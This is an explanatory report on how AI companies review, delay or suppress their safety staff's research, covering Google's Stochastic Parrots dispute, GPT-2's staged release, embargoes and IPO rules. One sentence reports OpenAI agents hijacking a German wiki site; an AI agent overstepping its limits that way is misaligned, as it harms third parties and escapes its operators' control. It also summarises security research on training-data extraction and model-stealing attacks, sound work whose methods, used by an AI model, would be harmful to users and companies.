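# How Communications Review Shapes What Safety Staff Inside AI Companies Can Say

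## From an internal concern to a public statement

AI companies employ people to find out how their products can cause harm, but also control much of what those people may tell anyone else. They do this mainly through publication review, also known as prepublication review, in which the company checks a paper, post or talk before release and can delay, change or stop it. Employment contracts, rules about who may speak to whom, and managers' everyday decisions add to that control.

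### Who safety staff are and what they produce

Safety staff are employees whose job is to study, test for or advise on the harms of their company's AI. The term includes ethics, policy and societal-impact researchers as well as people with "safety" in their title. Some hold an embedded ethics role, which means they are responsible for ethics or safety within a product or research organisation and report to its managers. Safety staff work on a wide range of subjects. For example, OpenAI's advertisement for a *Model Policy Manager* lists catastrophic risk, mental health and teen safety among one team's areas.

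Safety staff publish research papers and help write system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Miles Brundage credited the policy teams he had led with OpenAI's first several system cards, its programme for having outsiders probe models for faults, and papers on regulation and the social effects of language models. Other staff write safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some prepare evidence for outside evaluators, independent organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for one evaluator, METR, during an investigation in 2026, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), a letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni after OpenAI dismissed all three.

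Staff also give talks, write blog posts, testify and argue on social media, sometimes bluntly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). A month later Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

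Safety staff already say a good deal in public. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described "largely freewheeling policies" that let top researchers post their views on X, and reported that more than 1,000 employees had backed one petition about the pace of AI development. These are mostly opinions, though, and staff can give an opinion about risk without using company data. Publishing a measured result requires that data and involves more steps.

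### One finding, from memo to paper

In a hypothetical case, a safety team runs 1,000 test conversations in which simulated users ask a chatbot about medicines, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30 of them (3%). Of these failures, 24 occur in the 200 conversations where the user mentions an existing illness, a rate of 12%. The other 6 occur in the remaining 800 conversations, a rate of less than 1%. The team reports these results in a memo to its manager.

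At this point the finding is an internal concern, and a company may have a formal process for handling it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society, including concerns about unsafe model outputs. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, anonymously if they wish. Compliance staff consult subject experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. For misconduct reports, the company aims to reply within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within thirty days, but it sets no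 such deadlines for safety concerns.

None of these steps leads to publication. The company could fix the model, close the file and tell nobody about the 3%. To make the result public, the team has to write a paper and get approval from a different set of people. The reviewers and their order vary between companies, and in a small firm one person may do several of the jobs.

The team's manager acts first, by deciding whether anyone has time to turn the memo into a paper. She can approve a draft, ask for more tests, or move the team to other work without having to explain why. She may also decide whose names go on the paper, and can remove an author who has fallen out with the company.

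Product managers will probably want to wait for a coming fix and have the team rerun the test on the next version. That is a fair request when early publication would expose a flaw that users cannot avoid. But they can repeat it indefinitely, since there is always a next version. They may add that the testers wrote the conversations to provoke failures, so 3% is not the rate among real users. If that is how the tests were written, narrowing the claim to "3% of adversarial tests" improves the paper. However, the power to narrow claims would also let product managers cut the 12% figure, to the paper's detriment.

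Security staff look for trade secrets and for information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm if published. If the draft reprints prompts that reliably produce instructions for a lethal dose, a reviewer can insist on redacting them. A reviewer can also remove the model's version or details of its training, which an outside scientist may need to repeat the test.

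Lawyers read the draft as possible evidence in a future lawsuit. A sentence showing that the company knew about dangerous advice in March would help anyone suing over an injury in June. The lawyers might propose replacing "dangerous advice" with "responses outside our guidelines", dropping the date, or not publishing at all. They may also ask the team to route further discussion through them, because attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice out of court evidence.

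Policy staff, who deal with governments, consider how legislators would use the number and may ask to hold the paper until after a vote. Communications staff enforce messaging discipline, the company's rules on who speaks for it, in what words and through which channels. They can choose the release date, move the result from a paper to an appendix of a system card, or rewrite the summary. Such reviews can be formal, like the one Google introduced in 2020 for research papers on sensitive topics.

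After this process, the public might read that the model avoided dangerous advice in 97% of adversarial test conversations and that a newer version does better. Both statements could be true, but they omit the 12% failure rate among people who are already ill.

### Blocking, altering, delaying, deterring

Publication review can affect a finding in four ways. It can block the paper entirely. It can change a word, a claim, a subgroup or an author. It can delay publication, perhaps until after the company has retired the model or the legislature has voted. It can also deter work before it reaches review, when staff who have watched a colleague's draft sit for eight months choose another topic or never submit what they have.

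Deterrence is often a chilling effect, in which people keep silent because they expect punishment or trouble, even though nobody has forbidden the particular statement. It is the hardest of the four to document. A blocked paper leaves a draft, an altered one leaves earlier versions, and a delay leaves dates, but a study that nobody proposed leaves no record, so the evidence comes largely from people who are leaving their companies.

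Brundage wrote that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him because OpenAI had become so high-profile and its outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles". He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and still thought some limits were reasonable, but they had "become too much" for him. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, also left after growing frustrated with limits on publishing. Korbak and colleagues warned in October 2026 that their own dismissals had left former colleagues guessing what was allowed. OpenAI responded that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

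Testimony from people who left is limited evidence because they differ from people who stay and tend to have several reasons for leaving. Brundage, for example, also wanted to be more independent and felt he had done much of what he came to do. Such testimony establishes that review put some people off, but it is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

If any of the four effects applies more strongly to bad news than to good news, the company publishes selectively, releasing favourable results more often, sooner or in better terms than unfavourable ones. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), a company can do this without fabricating anything, and outsiders without access to internal records will find it very difficult to detect.

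### Why a private employer can do this

Under US law, a company is the legal author of any paper its safety staff write as part of their regular duties. It also owns the copyright unless it has signed an agreement to the contrary with the employee, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Works Made for Hire* (2021). Copyright covers the paper's text and charts but not the facts it reports, such as a model failing 30 tests out of 1,000. Companies rely on contracts to keep those facts confidential.

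People often confuse two kinds of contract. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to disclose the company's non-public information. Until the invented paper comes out, they can't mention the 3%, even in a speech praising the company for measuring it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even with true or public information. A former employee bound by one would still risk breaking it by quoting the published 3% and adding that the company had been careless. Current and former AI company staff objected to both kinds of agreement in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and they separately asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism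 over risk.

Companies can back up their contracts with the power to dismiss staff. Most US employment is "at will", which means either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not prohibit. Kragie (2023), in *Free Speech Rights in Private Employment?*, estimated that at-will employment covers up to 78.8% of American workers, and cited a finding that about three-quarters of workers wrongly believe they have more rights than they do. A company can therefore make publication review a condition of the job and fire someone who posts the 3% figure without review.

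The constitutional right to free speech does not change this, because the First Amendment restrains only government. The Supreme Court called this "a commonplace" in *Hudgens v. NLRB* in 1976. Freedom Forum explains in *'Congress Shall Make No Law'* that the amendment applies to public employers and not to private ones. A scientist at a federal laboratory could at least raise a constitutional claim over a suppressed paper, but one at Anthropic or Google could not.

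Federal labour law offers a little more protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. But it excludes supervisors, which may rule out some team leads, and it is less suited to protecting criticism of a product. Kragie recounts a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court held that employees who sponsored or distributed 5,000 handbills attacking the quality of what their company sold had been disloyal and could be fired for it. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly that ruling applies. One denied protection to sandwich-shop workers who, while campaigning for paid sick leave, put up posters suggesting that customers could not tell a sick worker's sandwich from a healthy one's. Another protected cable technicians who said on television that their employer had pressed them to lie to customers.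 The Act probably doesn't cover a paper on a chatbot's medical advice, because the paper raises no grievance about its writers' own work, as both of those groups did.

Whistleblower laws protect certain reports to certain recipients. A lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says that California's protections cover disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. OpenAI's own rules for US staff are similar. Staff may report to regulators, Congress or a state attorney general without telling the company first, but unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, counts as misconduct. The invented team could send its 3% figure to the California attorney general, but would need permission to send it to a professor of pharmacology.

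### The two sides

Companies have good reasons to read what their staff are about to publish. Reviewers catch errors, keep users' private conversations, security weaknesses and dangerous instructions out of print, and stop one team from giving away what another spent a year building. A company's statements also carry unusual weight. eWeek reported that after Cunningham left OpenAI, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had a responsibility because it was a leader in AI as well as an observer of it. Kwon added that he was not against discussing hard subjects. Even the lawyer in Nolan's article, who withheld judgment on the October dismissals, thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection.

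The public, however, depends on safety staff. "Employees are an important line of safety defense," said Lawrence Lessig, the unpaid lawyer for the signatories of the 2024 letter, in remarks that Time reprinted. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research, yet companies have large-scale data on how people use their products that outsiders mostly lack. If review removes unwelcome findings, the public can see that a company has safety staff but cannot trust the results it publishes. Critics call the worst version of this "ethics washing", which means using visible ethics work to gain trust or ward off regulation without changing what the company does.

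The public depends on insiders for some findings more than others. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that the public learned of it from independent researchers. The invented 3% would be even easier for an outsider to find, since anyone with an account could hold 1,000 conversations with a released chatbot. But outsiders cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear view on what companies will do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

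## Reviewing papers for harm to the company's reputation

In 2020 Google added a step to its publication review, which already checked papers for trade secrets. Under the new step, which Google called the "sensitive topics" review, authors working on certain subjects also had to consult the people who protect the company's legal position and public image. Reuters revealed the review that December, using internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. Insurance Journal ran the Reuters report as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

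### How the "sensitive topics" review worked

Projects needed the extra review if they dealt with certain topics. Google's internal pages listed dozens, including face and sentiment analysis, sorting people by race, gender or politics, COVID-19, religion, China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend web content. The list also included looking for bias in Google's own services.

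Some of these subjects call for care whoever does the research, such as software that guesses people's politics from their photographs, which could do real harm. That risk doesn't as easily explain why the oil industry and insurance were included. One page told research staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", so reputation was an official ground for review.

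Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing a listed topic. Their papers also had to pass the standard check for problems such as disclosing trade secrets, a concern that later led Google DeepMind to embargo some papers. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that the new process added a round of scrutiny to that check, and three current employees said the new process began in June 2020.

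Early consultation lets researchers learn of an objection before they have spent months on a study. But Google officials also stepped in at the end of studies. In at least three cases, they asked authors not to cast the company's technology in a negative light.

One paper was about recommendation systems, which services like YouTube use to choose what each user sees. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean they should "hide from the real challenges". As worded, the request concerned only tone, but the paper's content also changed. A draft had raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization, whereas the published version said it could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also told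 reviewers that they had removed all references to Google products. Reuters did not establish which of these changes the manager's note caused.

The mildest case was a paper on foreign-language understanding. According to one source, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. In the published version, the authors still say that they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader could infer that Google Translate made the mistakes.

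In the third case, researchers had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. In February 2021 one of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, described the edits to hundreds of colleagues in an email that Reuters obtained, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He said company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the researchers to delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding about copyrighted content.

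Google replied that it had no problem with the paper's subject, but had edited thoroughly because it found legal terms used inaccurately. That could well explain editing "breach", which has a legal meaning that a computer scientist might get wrong, but not "concerns". It is also a poor reason to delete a result.

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen researchers. In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the risks of large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous collections of writing. Google was already using one, BERT, in its search engine.

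Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that developers should ask whether ever larger language models were worth the harm and expense. Training them used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit. The training data came largely from the internet, over-represented the views of dominant groups, and was too vast to check properly. Building ever larger models also drew effort away from other research. The models wrote fluently without understanding anything, like a parrot that strings words together by probability, and readers could mistake the output for something a person meant. The paper reported no new experiments, but recommended weighing environmental harm and expense first and building only datasets small enough to document.

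Gebru told several people at Google about the project. When she mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of research, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. She also told the communications department. Vice reported that she submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and that it was approved a day later. The authors then sent it to an academic conference.

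About six weeks later Megan Kacholia, a Google Research vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia ordered her to either retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several colleagues within a week. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a written list of objections, but told him to read it to Gebru and not to send it. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the objections were that the authors had handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and the list contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper, and titled it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still did not know who her critics were.

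Kacholia wrote back on November 30, asking only for confirmation that the authors would withdraw the paper or remove Google's name. The next day Gebru said she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to settle her team. That day she also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI lab, accusing the company of silencing marginalized people and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because "there is zero accountability".

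Kacholia rejected the terms on December 2. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the mailing-list message were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Mitchell, who had also worked on the paper, criticised Google publicly over Gebru's exit. She then used a script to search her company email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. The company told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents" and of colleagues' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment. Her dismissal therefore resulted from the dispute over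 the paper, but Google's stated reason was her handling of files, and a company could enforce such a rule against anyone.

The paper came out anyway with four listed authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to an acknowledgment, seven people did the work and their employer required some of them to remove their names.

### Google's account against the documents

Dean gave the company's side in an email to staff. His main points were that the authors had submitted the paper too late, that they had ignored relevant research, and that Gebru had resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the email in full, after Gebru's mailing-list message.

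Dean wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline. The dates Vice reported support his account. But Gebru's colleagues published figures from Google's internal reviews showing that most approvals came right before a deadline and 41% came after it, so the company seems to have routinely tolerated such lateness. Someone at Google also approved the paper, and while lateness might explain a hasty approval, it is a weak reason to demand a retraction six weeks later.

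The charge that the paper omitted research is stronger, at least on energy. The authors relied on a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that an automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A Google-led paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), later put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower. Strubell's group had assumed that the search used full-size models, but Google's researchers had used small stand-ins to save time and money. The Google-led paper acknowledged that outsiders could not easily see this from the original publication.

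However, the same paper estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure, and that training four large Google models had emitted between 4 and 96 tonnes each. Dean was right that the disputed figure was badly wrong and that efficient data centers matter a great deal, but the authors' general worry about how much energy large models use was still valid.

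The published version of *Stochastic Parrots* still contains its clearest error, the figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, even though Google's review was supposed to protect quality. Somebody at Google could have given the authors the right number in November, but by Gebru's account nobody suggested any specific change. The authors share the blame, because Dean had publicly criticised their treatment of energy before they finished revising.

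Dean also complained that the authors had overlooked recent work on reducing bias. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the draft had 128 references and mentioned efforts to shrink models and to measure their bias. This answers only part of the complaint, because measuring bias is different from reducing it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper.

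Saying that Gebru "resigned" leaves out too much to be a fair description. She had said she would go if Google refused her terms, and her public summary of the offer, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, ended "if not then I can work on a last date". But she proposed to leave later, after a transition, and Kacholia ended her employment at once, citing a different email. Vice also reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats a worker in this position as fired.

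None of this establishes why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, although there is much better evidence of how Google handled it. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, and Simonite could not find out who made the decision. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war between Google's several responsible-AI teams. Gebru had also clashed with managers over diversity for two years, and Google said managers had held back their feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company.

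### What Google changed in 2021

On February 18, 2021, Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. The next day, when it fired Mitchell, the company said it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings. It also announced that diversity results would affect executives' pay and that it would have new procedures for sensitive departures.

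Research managers discussed publication review at a staff meeting that Friday, and Reuters obtained a recording. Dean said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, promised researchers a questionnaire by the end of June to assess a project's risk and help them through the process. She said most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

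Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite that this meant projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from company lawyers and product teams, the departments whose involvement had caused the trouble.

A 2022 dispute over chip design gives some idea of how the process worked afterwards. Google researchers had reported in *Nature* that AI could lay out computer chips faster and better than people. Satrajit Chatterjee, a research manager, doubted it. Google let him and several collaborators, including outsiders, write a rebuttal, which they submitted to a "resolution committee", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*. The committee rejected it. Ghahramani said Google had "rigorously investigated" the rebuttal's technical claims and that it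 didn't meet the company's standards. The authors asked to take the matter to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google fired Chatterjee soon afterwards, Android Police reported.

Google said it had cause to fire Chatterjee. Anna Goldie, a lead author on the *Nature* paper, accused him of harassing her and a colleague for years by spreading misinformation about their work. His lawyer denied this. Chatterjee sued, and Ortiz Law Office's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) alleges that he had blown the whistle on fraudulent statements. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed his retaliation claims to go ahead, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). A ruling at that stage decides whether the claims are good enough to argue in court, not whether they are true.

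The process looks better than the one Gebru faced. Chatterjee's group could write to a committee, got months of consideration, and had a reviewer who said he had examined their technical claims. But again, a paper critical of Google did not come out, while the one favourable to it did. Patrick Madden, a chip-design specialist at Binghamton University who read both papers, thought the *Nature* paper lacked a good point of comparison and said he had never seen that in a paper before (Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*). This is only one person's opinion, and the rebuttal may have had faults too, but it raises the possibility that Google held the two papers to different standards.

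### How an opaque review discourages critical work

The deterrent effect of review depends on what researchers expect to happen, and Google's process in 2020 made that hard to predict.

The criteria were vague. Researchers can tell from a list of topics when they will face extra review, but not what they have to do to pass. "Too bleak" is no clearer, because an author cannot know how much gloom is acceptable. The safe response is to cut more than any reviewer would have asked for, or to pick another subject.

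Gebru did not know who her reviewers were, so she could not tell whether they understood the field or ran a product that the paper criticised. Academic journals also keep reviewers anonymous, which lets them be frank. But journal authors know who the editor is and receive the reviewers' comments. They can also try another journal if they are rejected, while an employee can seek approval only from their employer.

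When a company gives its objections to a paper only orally, the author has trouble answering them and the company can easily revise them later. Other authors also can't learn from them. If Google had written down what was wrong with the energy section, any colleague working on the same subject could have avoided the mistake.

Reviewers waste more of researchers' time when they block a paper late. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a study takes six months and reviewers block 40% of critical papers. If they block them once the studies are finished, researchers spend an average of ten months for each critical paper published (6 ÷ 0.6). If they block them after two weeks, the average is about 6.3 months. A favourable paper that nobody blocks takes six months, and a researcher who needs publications for a promotion would notice the difference between six months and ten.

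This is an argument for the early consultation in Google's policy. An early refusal saves the researcher work, but it also leaves no draft, so it is harder for anyone else to discover. Early refusals would be better for the public only if there were written records of them.

Bender expected the dispute to make Google's researchers worry about when the company would next retract something (Alabama Public Radio). But Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and that the company had approved dozens by Gebru and her Google co-authors. Google researchers also told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections. These accounts suggest that outright blocking was rare, but they are weak evidence of how many papers reviewers softened or how many studies nobody proposed.

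### Telling quality control from reputation control

Dean wrote that Google wanted to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in the rigor of its reviews. That is a reasonable aim, and the energy figure shows that insiders can catch errors that outsiders miss. But a reviewer worried about bad publicity can always find something in a paper to call a quality problem, and will often be right.

One useful test is whether the reviewer can name something false, unsupported or missing, and will approve the paper once the authors fix it. Another is whether the reviewer would ask for the same change in a paper that made the company look good. Outsiders can sometimes apply the first test when a draft leaks, but they usually need internal records for the second. A company could run the second test itself by replacing its name in a draft with a competitor's and seeing whether reviewers still object.

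Correcting the 284 tonnes would easily pass both tests. So would replacing "breach" if the authors had used it wrongly. Changing "concerns" to "considerations" fails the first test because the original word wasn't false. Removing YouTube from a paper on recommendation systems probably fails the second, because it is hard to imagine a reviewer doing the same to a paper that praised YouTube. The deleted passage on copyright and privacy law is harder to judge. Computer scientists do get the law wrong, but a lawyer who thought the passage was wrong could have corrected it instead.

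The order to Gebru is harder to defend as quality control, because Google would have accepted either a retraction or the same paper without its employees' names. A company, like a university, may reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers weak, but removing the names would not have corrected any errors. It would only have hidden from readers that Google's own ethics researchers had written the paper.

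## Reviewing papers for trade secrets and dangerous information

A company may need to hold back a paper because it would reveal a discovery that was expensive to make to a rival, expose users' conversations, or show readers how to attack a system still in use. These are much better reasons to review papers before publication than wanting them to have a positive tone, as Google's managers did in 2020.

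### What review can protect

The transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017, is the clearest example of how publishing can hurt a company. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and investors later worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Others gained from Google's openness, but a company that could never keep its discoveries secret would have less reason to pay for research.

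A short delay before publishing a security weakness protects users. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages of its training data, including a real person's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, which gave OpenAI the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a fix.

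Sometimes leaving out one fact is enough. In 2024 some of the same researchers showed that anyone could use ordinary queries to recover part of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also worked out an internal dimension of a more important model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but left the number out of the paper at OpenAI's request. Readers still learned that the attack worked, what it cost and how to defend against it.

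Information hazards are harder because there may be no fix that removes the danger. If a paper prints a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen, readers can still use them after the company fixes the chatbot. A reviewer could reasonably cut the instructions permanently but leave in the fact that the chatbot gave them.

Protecting users' privacy rarely requires more than careful editing. Research on how people use chatbots draws on conversations they thought were private, and a quotation can identify someone even without a name. That is a good reason to remove examples from a paper, but it seldom justifies removing statistics such as a failure rate across thousands of conversations, which almost never identify anyone.

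### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 is the best-known early example of an AI company withholding a model on safety grounds. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a version about a twelfth of the size, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

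Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his post about it *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-size model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy for anyone to download. They said it had taken about $50,000 worth of computing.

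When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People in a survey by Cornell researchers gave the largest model's writing a credibility score of almost 7 out of 10, so the worry about convincing fake text had some basis. OpenAI's own detection software recognised the model's output about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone.

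The immediate danger was therefore smaller than OpenAI had feared. The delay still wasn't foolish, because nobody could have known this in February, and waiting nine months did fairly little harm to other researchers. But the smaller danger doesn't prove that the delay prevented anything. OpenAI did well to give its reason publicly, describe what it was withholding, and report afterwards on whether the fear had come true.

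Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026 with a far more capable model, Claude Mythos, which it at first gave only to selected partners for security work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic still published a system card for the model. In both cases the company limited access to the model but told the public about the danger. Reviewers who block a safety paper about a product already on sale do the reverse, because people can use the product but aren't told what the paper found.

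### When the company is selling shares

US securities law gives lawyers another reason to watch what staff say. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus describing its business and risks, and it is legally liable for the contents. Until it files, it generally may not promote the shares, and regulators can treat publicity that raises interest in the company as promotion.

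Anthropic entered this period in 2026. On June 1, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus. Anthropic (2026) issued the notice under Rule 135, which lets a company say little more than that it plans an offering. Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the offering, as the blog Financial Samurai describes in *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*. Financial Samurai expected a filing soon after September 7 and thought Anthropic had already lost this protection. But Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, so the 30 days began only in late September. Because filing dates slip, cautious lawyers may restrict what staff say for months.

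Senior safety staff at Anthropic kept talking publicly, whatever the company's lawyers advised. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while stressing that current models posed little risk. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Both were senior people giving opinions, so we can't infer from their statements whether a junior researcher could have published an awkward test result that month.

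The rules on promotion are a weak reason to stop a paper on a model's failures. They exist mainly to prevent companies from talking up their shares, which such a paper is unlikely to do. Lawyers have more reason to worry that staff will publicly describe risks the prospectus leaves out. Investors can sue if the prospectus omits something important, and a safety researcher's public warning would help them argue that the company knew about it. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* pointed out that Hubinger had spoken when the prospectus was expected within weeks. A company can avoid this mismatch by quieting its staff or by telling investors about the same risks.

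Anthropic's IPO filing told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also treated the company's safety positions as a business risk, warning that they could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI risk, complained in his close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". If he is right, investors learned more about the fears of Anthropic's safety staff from social media than from the prospectus.

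Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Employees of a listed company may not trade on important unpublished information or pass it to others who will. A serious safety finding could count as such information, for instance if it would delay a launch. The simplest precaution is to tell fewer people, but that would keep safety staff from studying problems they don't know about.

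As a different precaution before the listing, Anthropic discussed making ordinary employees sell shares through plans that fix the timing, amount and price in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Companies usually reserve such plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff. *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, cites one person with knowledge of the discussions who said the aim was to keep information flowing freely among staff. Anthropic had not reached a known decision by late July, but the idea is good for safety work because it limits what employees do with their shares instead of what they may learn.

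Publishing a finding to everyone at once generally doesn't break the trading rules. These rules justify some control over timing and over private tips to investors, but not suppressing a paper. Fortune (2026) expected both companies to have to disclose their risks in prospectuses, so OpenAI's staff may soon face the same questions.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

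An embargo like this is a fairly mild way to protect a trade secret, because it gives Google a head start on a new training method and then lets everyone read about it. The delay does more harm when a paper describes a particular model's faults, because the company may have replaced the model before the six months are up. The public also doesn't know how DeepMind decides which papers are "strategic".

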